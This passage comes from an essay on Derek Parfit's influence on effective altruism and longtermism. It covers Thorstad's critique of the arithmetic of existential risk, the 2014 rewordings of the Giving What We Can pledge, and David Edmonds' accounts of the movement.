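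*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) sets out an estimate of the lost future. A population of a billion on Earth for a billion years would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years. If *F*, the lost future, is 10¹⁶ lives, the loss from extinction is more than a million times the loss from near-extinction. Bostrom inferred that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

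Nick Beckstead wrote his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), at Rutgers University in New Jersey before joining Bostrom's institute, though it often appears alongside the Oxford texts. He discusses Parfit's population ethics at length. His main addition was that extinction is only one way to affect the far future, since a small change in the course of civilisation could also matter enormously if it lasted.

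Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) opens with the idea that human history may be just beginning, which is close to the title of Parfit's last section. Ord supplied the probabilities that Parfit had left out, estimating the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. William MacAskill discusses Parfit in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a chapter on whether it is good to make happy people. In 2021, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves estimated that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents for each life it could be expected to save.

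By this point, Parfit's successors had moved from his claim that extinction is far worse than near-extinction to the claim that reducing the chance of extinction is among the best uses of money. The second claim also depends on how much the money changes that chance and on what happens afterwards.

### Lives that never begin

Anyone who holds a strict person-affecting view can reject the argument at an earlier step. On this view, extinction is not bad for people who never exist, so the extra loss from extinction is again only 80 million deaths, and Bostrom's large numbers make no difference. Thorstad does not rely on this objection himself, but he remarks that neutrality about creating happy people may hold even when the numbers are astronomical. Many members of the public also seem to be close to neutral. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the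 world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint.

Parfit could answer with his late view that existing can be good for people even if never existing would not have been worse for them. His case of the childless generation that lives for a thousand years is harder to dismiss, because anyone who thinks something is wrong in that case must care about more than harm to particular people.

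People who see no value in extra happy lives may still care about things that present people have begun, and they can regret that extinction would leave every project unfinished and end every culture and family line. This is a good reason to think the last 80 million deaths worse than any other 80 million. It is a weaker reason to think them worse than the 7.92 billion before them, because the loss of a present project does not grow with each future century that extinction prevents. The loss of Parfit's ideal goods does grow in that way, but a strict person-affecting view cannot count that loss if nobody is around to miss them. Someone can therefore consistently hold that extinction is uniquely bad and doubt that it is *far* worse than near-extinction.

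### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. He was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he wrote *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), which begins from Parfit's comparison. He challenges the combination of two beliefs that many longtermists hold: that existential risk is very high, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

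Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of all later ones. That equals five centuries of value if *r* is 20% and fifty if *r* is 2%. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points in the first case and one point in the second, so the expected gain in both is half a century of value. The starting risk cancels out, and even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century of value.

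Risk works much like the pure time discounting that Parfit rejected, but it discounts later lives because they probably won't happen, without assuming that they matter less. It also affects his original comparison. At a constant 20% risk per century, peace leads to about four more centuries on average, or 40 billion lives. If survivors of the 99% war recovered at once, going from that war to extinction would lose about five times as many lives as going from peace to that war. If rebuilding took two centuries, Parfit's ranking would hold only narrowly, with losses of about 26 billion and 22 billion lives respectively.

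Thorstad then makes the model more generous by letting the value of each century grow linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century when the risk is 20% and fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. Faster growth widens the gap. *High Risk, Low Reward*, a shorter version for an Oxford blog, points out that on these assumptions, people who think the danger is great should be less enthusiastic about reducing it.

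The other paper applies the same thinking to published estimates. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts ten million centuries. For that to have even a one in a hundred million chance, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the figures many longtermists give for this century. So a cut that sounds tiny requires a huge reduction in risk across centuries that nobody alive can control. Thorstad also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing biological risks. Their cheapest model put this at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

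Thorstad himself identifies one good reply, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. Risk may be high now but fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the figure falls to a tenth of one century. Similarly, a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying only this weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it, but has less reason if the same risk continues every day for a year, because they will almost certainly die anyway.

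Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that unity would have only a limited effect: a country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if the whole world acted together, and China or India would have about six times as many. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will buy more safety, much as they spend more on clean air. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it.

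His critics have tried to supply better reasons. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, appeals to settlements beyond the Earth. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a broader reply to Thorstad, appeals to artificial intelligence, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote but sets aside. It argues that people do not face the risk from a superintelligent system afresh each century. Either such a system is impossible, or humanity survives its arrival, or humanity does not, and a benign system might then suppress the other dangers for good. This objection is fair, because Thorstad's calculation does treat risk as recurring. But the reply works only if the system is benign and keeps the risk close to zero for a very long time.

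The hypothesis need not be probable, however. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in each of the next two centuries and none for the rest of Parfit's billion years, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of reaching the safe period from 64% to 65.6%. That increase is worth an expected 160,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario only a 1% chance should still value the cut at 1,600 centuries. Thorstad has conceded in an online discussion that even a one in a million chance of a strong time of perils can restore astronomical value on many assumptions. Those assumptions have to include a future much larger than Parfit's, because with a one in a million chance of his billion years, the cut is worth less than a fifth of a century.

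In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) takes one of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, 10⁵² happy people, and gives it a one in ten thousand chance of being right. He concludes that almost any reduction in existential risk is worth making, however small. The multiplication is correct, but the same method can justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny chance of a large enough benefit, and many people take that as a reason to distrust it. Thorstad thinks objections to longtermism should be considered together, with each lowering the estimated value by some orders of magnitude, so no single objection has to refute longtermism on its own.

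## The Giving What We Can pledge and the turn to the long term

Giving What We Can is an Oxford charity whose members publicly promise to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective organisations. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both young philosophers, founded it in December 2009, according to the University of Oxford. Parfit and John Broome had supervised Ord's doctorate, but the charity's direct inspiration was Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nobody thinks it is all right to let the child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes. Singer argued that people in rich countries do much the same when they could save a life by giving to charity and don't.

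In a tribute on Giving What We Can's page of members' stories, *Wondering what it's like to pledge to give more*, Singer dates the start of effective altruism from the charity's founding. In the biography, Edmonds calls Singer the movement's intellectual father and Parfit its grandfather. An in-joke was that anyone who came to work for Giving What We Can had to own *Reasons and Persons*, and some people kept one copy at home and another at the office.

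Edmonds also sees an indirect influence through Singer, who has called Parfit the only genius he ever knew. He told Yeoh that Singer is in a way Parfit's disciple, and Singer said in HuffPost's *How To Do Good* that Parfit influenced him "in many ways". But the Singer essay that inspired Giving What We Can was about famine and present poverty, so Parfit's influence on Singer can't explain why the movement turned to the distant future. Edmonds explains that turn by a dispute about the wording of a pledge.

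### What Parfit objected to

Parfit did not sign until 2014, after arguing over the text. He wanted members to make a promise, not a pledge. Edmonds told Yeoh that he had tried and failed to find out why, and the organisers never understood it either. Parfit disliked the word "giving" because it suggested that the money was rightfully the donor's, whereas he thought people in rich countries were merely lucky. He also disliked the name "Giving What We Can", since people can obviously give more than 10%. At least one member has done so. Allan Saldanha, an audit manager who joined in 2014, began at 10% and raised his donations over the years until he planned to give 75%.

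Parfit lost all these arguments. Members still "pledge" to "give", and the charity has kept its name.

Parfit's main concern was that Giving What We Can dealt only with poverty. He thought donors should be able to put some or all of their money towards future problems such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change because, as he had long argued, extinction would be far worse than near-extinction. According to the biography, others came to agree with him and the charity rewrote the pledge. Edmonds went further in the interview, saying that the organisers negotiated with Parfit, the pledge changed soon afterwards, and "that really is the beginning of long-termism, I think". Once members could give to future causes, the movement took up questions about pandemics and AI.

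### Two rewordings in one year

Giving What We Can in fact changed the pledge twice in 2014. In *GWWC Pledge History* (2023), Jeff Kaufman traced the text through dated copies of web pages in the Internet Archive. The middle column gives the purpose the donations had to serve.

| Date | Purpose of the donations | Could they go to reducing existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| In use on 26 July 2011 | "fight poverty in developing countries" | Only if that was the best way to fight poverty there |
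| Introduced between 8 February and 3 June 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | Yes, if that was the best way to help present and future people there |
| Introduced between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" | Yes, if that was the best way to help anyone |

Kaufman calls the winter rewording the big change, and it is the one that members argued about, but it does not fit Edmonds' story. Michelle Hutchinson set out the case for it on behalf of the staff in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* on 22 October 2014. She wrote that it was unlikely to make a difference to people who wanted to make the future go well, because the existing pledge "already explicitly includes people who will live in the future". It would let in people who thought the best way to prevent suffering was to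 help animals, for example by campaigning against factory farming.

Hutchinson's reason was cause neutrality, the principle that donors should choose whichever cause does the most good and stay ready to change their minds. Someone who moved from fighting poverty to fighting factory farming would have had to leave Giving What We Can, even if they still gave 10% to the charity they thought most effective. Singer and MacAskill were both about to publish books on effective altruism, and she wanted newcomers to have one clear thing to do. Adding a second pledge seemed likely to confuse people. The charity had once offered a "Give More Tomorrow" pledge for people waiting for a pay rise, but it never caught on.

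The members who replied to an earlier consultation had split about evenly. Opponents said that nearly everyone who is serious about morality admires giving to the very poor, while animal welfare and existential risk have much weaker common-sense appeal. One feared that the fight against poverty would become a façade maintained by insiders who privately thought other causes mattered more. Several people who had refused to sign said they would join if the wording changed.

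Giving What We Can (2014) announced the new text in its review of the year, after "lots of discussion and input". The charity still evaluated only poverty charities, and the review ended with hopes for progress against extreme poverty. Membership jumped that winter, mostly because some members ran a New Year pledging event. Of the 83 people who joined through it, 7 said they would give to causes other than poverty, as did about 7 more who joined separately in those weeks. Some of these people may have had animals in mind, so probably very few joined for the sake of the distant future.

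The rewording of early 2014 fits Edmonds' account much better. It added the words "now and in the years to come". In the comments on *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, Hutchinson explained that these were meant to make clear that people alive now are not the only ones who matter. She said the staff, many of whom were philosophers, had spent quite a while trying to keep the phrase free of philosophical jargon. The new wording is very close to what Parfit was asking for. The reference to developing countries remained, but it was a weak restriction, because most of the world's people live in those countries and a global catastrophe would fall mainly on them.

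It is much harder to show that Parfit was responsible. Kaufman could find no public discussion of the early rewording and asked his readers to point him to one. Neither he nor Hutchinson mentions Parfit. Edmonds gives the year of Parfit's signature but not the month, so Parfit may have signed before the text changed, in which case he signed without getting what he wanted. The lack of any public record is only weak evidence against Parfit's influence, since a negotiation with one elderly philosopher would have been private, and Edmonds knew many of the people he was writing about. But the rewording also has more ordinary explanations. Giving What We Can launched a new website in April 2014, which was an obvious occasion to revise the text. Kaufman notes that the new wording also covered charities that save lives without making anyone less poor, and projects that take years to produce benefits.

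If this was the start of longtermism, many members did not notice. One had thought the phrase referred to donating in later years, and was surprised to learn from Hutchinson that others were giving to the Future of Humanity Institute. Another reader had refused to take the pledge unless it changed, but reconsidered when he learned what it already covered. In 2023 a reader of Kaufman's history still thought the phrase meant that donors must keep checking which organisations are most effective.

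### Existential risk before the pledge

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, opened at Oxford in 2005, well before the university had Giving What We Can, Ord's poverty charity. Bostrom's first paper on the cost of extinction came before the institute, and Beckstead finished his thesis in 2013. Ord was at the Oxford Martin School when he founded Giving What We Can, and he later took a research post at Bostrom's institute. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

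Hutchinson believed that some members of Giving What We Can had been giving to the Future of Humanity Institute for many years. Another commenter said that the charity had accepted donations against existential risk as fulfilling the pledge since at least 2011, when the pledge's wording covered only fighting poverty. The charity let members donate anywhere as long as they were interpreting the pledge sincerely. For example, Hutchinson said that someone who thought biological terrorism was the biggest risk to the poor could fulfil the pledge by donating to organisations that fight it.

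Some of this money funded work on AI even before the winter rewording. By October 2014, members had donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It ranked 42nd of 43 charities by how much members had given, so the sums were small.

The same commenter thought that much of the management of the Centre for Effective Altruism, set up in 2012 to house Giving What We Can and its sister organisation 80,000 Hours, already cared more about existential risk, animals and other speculative causes than about poverty. Another said that people with those priorities commonly saw poverty as a good way to introduce newcomers to the movement, who would then switch causes. A third doubted it. These are impressions from an online argument, but they make it hard to believe that the movement's leaders needed Parfit to tell them in 2014 that the future mattered.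 If they had learned it from him, it was probably from *Reasons and Persons*. So the early rewording openly permitted members to do what some of them were already doing.

### Parfit's talks

All Souls hosted a conference called Good Done Right from 7 to 9 July 2014. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Good Done Right*, described it as the first academic conference on effective altruism. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Call for Registration* listed speakers including Bostrom, Ord, Beckstead and Rachel Glennerster of MIT's Poverty Action Lab. Four of the speakers came from the Future of Humanity Institute. Longtermists were therefore prominent in the movement months before the winter rewording.

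Parfit's notes for the occasion survive as *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion* (2014). He did not discuss donations or extinction there. In April 2015 he spoke on effective altruism at Harvard. When the movement asked for his explicit endorsement in 2016, he replied at once that he would be happy to be an adviser.

Parfit's best-known talk to effective altruists was about poverty. Giving What We Can organised it at the Oxford Union, the student debating society. Edmonds dates it to June 2015, but some bibliographies give 10 October because the Oxford Union put the video online that day. In his *Full address* (2015), Parfit said he was "immensely heartened" by groups at Oxford, Harvard, Rutgers and elsewhere trying to relieve the suffering and early deaths of some of the world's two billion poorest people. He called this the "greatest moral problem" that rich people were likely to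 face, and the one on which they were most likely to act in seriously wrong ways. According to a blogger's summary, *Derek Parfit on Giving* (2016), he also discussed how much people should donate and whether they should join an aid agency or earn as much as possible and give it away.

The speech fits poorly with a view of Parfit as mainly a longtermist. He gave it six months after the pledge had stopped mentioning developing countries, yet he still described the movement as a campaign against poverty. This is consistent with his view of extinction, because he was talking about what rich people are likely to do wrong, not about which outcome would be worst. Nearly everyone in the audience would decide what to do with their income, while hardly anyone would ever have a say in whether there was a nuclear war.

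That reconciliation is less comfortable when the same 10% could go to either cause. Edmonds reports that Parfit wanted the movement to turn towards the long term rather than focus only on the present. But he asked for the pledge to give donors the option of putting part of the money towards the long term, and a donor could do that and still send most of it to the poor.

According to Edmonds, Parfit had held both concerns all his adult life. As a student, he wrote an editorial for the Oxford magazine *Isis* that singled out the suffering a nuclear war might bring to a third of the world and the suffering the other two-thirds were already going through. Edmonds says Parfit was making the same case half a century later.

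The editorial is good evidence that Parfit worried about poverty and nuclear war from the start, but it doesn't contain the argument that longtermists took from him. The young Parfit counted a billion deaths but didn't mention the generations who would never live. He continued to pair the two subjects, and at the end of the third volume of *On What Matters* he planned a further book on practical questions, including global poverty and existential risk.

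### The critics in the biography

After telling the story of the pledge, Edmonds presents the case against effective altruism. One complaint is that its consequentialist instincts lead to strange advice. Someone who wants to help the poor might do more good as a bond trader who donates millions than as a charity worker, because another applicant would do the charity job about as well. Critics think this reasoning turns people into inputs for a calculation and leaves too little room for integrity or their own projects. The complaint Edmonds regards as more fundamental is that the movement is too individualistic and takes too little interest in history and politics. It tells people where to send money without asking which injustices made others poor or how society might change.

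Supporters reply that political activism is sometimes the most effective way to do good, and that they have never ruled it out. They also think it is legitimate for a person to ask what difference she can make in the world as it is. In private, some add that their critics are looking for an excuse to avoid making sacrifices. This is a guess about motives, and it would not answer the critics' objection even if it were right.

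The reply about activism is better, but it doesn't settle how often a movement that prefers measurable results will in practice choose political change, whose results are hard to measure. Edmonds has some sympathy with the critics here. While discussing health budgets with Yeoh, he remarked that people don't have to accept the status quo and could try to change it.

These criticisms would apply equally to a movement that Parfit had not influenced. The members who opposed the new pledge in 2014 made a complaint more closely tied to his influence. One had joined to support causes that demonstrably help people today, and did not want to lend credibility to causes whose benefits depended on untestable premises. He expected research to follow the interests of new members, so that poverty would gradually receive less attention. Hutchinson replied that the mission would stay the same. The objection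 is still serious, because nobody can count the catastrophes a research institute has prevented in the way that a bed net charity can count the children it protects.

### *Death in a Shallow Pond*

Edmonds returned to effective altruism in *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025), a history of Singer's thought experiment. The summary in New Books Network's *David Edmonds, "Death in a Shallow Pond"* describes how the thought experiment led some young philosophers to found the movement. It also gives much more space than the biography could to critics who think that charity perpetuates poverty by neglecting its causes. Edmonds concludes that the thought experiment can still shape how people live.

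In *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds* (2026), a review of the book for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Dylan Neri complains that Edmonds never discusses capitalism, even when he describes a movement that sends good people into finance. When critics call effective altruists a rich, white and male elite, Edmonds answers that more women have joined, that the proportion of white people is falling, and that most members say they are left-wing. Neri thinks this misses the point, because a more diverse group of clever people who believe they know best would still be an elite.

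He is right that changing the membership doesn't answer an objection to who holds power. He is less fair about the movement's advice. He presents 80,000 Hours as telling talented people to take high-paying jobs and donate, but a commenter on Hutchinson's paper noticed in 2014 that the organisation was moving away from that message towards careers with a direct effect. Neri also asks which charity the abolitionists should have given to. Abolitionists did raise money for societies that campaigned against slavery, and effective altruists say they allow that kind of giving.

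Parfit has a smaller part in this story. In the passages Neri quotes, he is a philosopher who impressed the young Singer, and an eccentric who made instant coffee with hot tap water to save the time of boiling a kettle. In an August 2026 interview for the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Edmonds said that Parfit's ideas were "influential in shaping" effective altruism, which the shallow pond had inspired.

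That claim is much milder than what Edmonds had told Yeoh three years earlier. He was promoting a book about Singer and mentioned Parfit in only one sentence, so he may not have changed his mind. But the milder claim is easier to defend, because Parfit could have shaped the movement through his books and pupils even if he never changed the pledge's wording.
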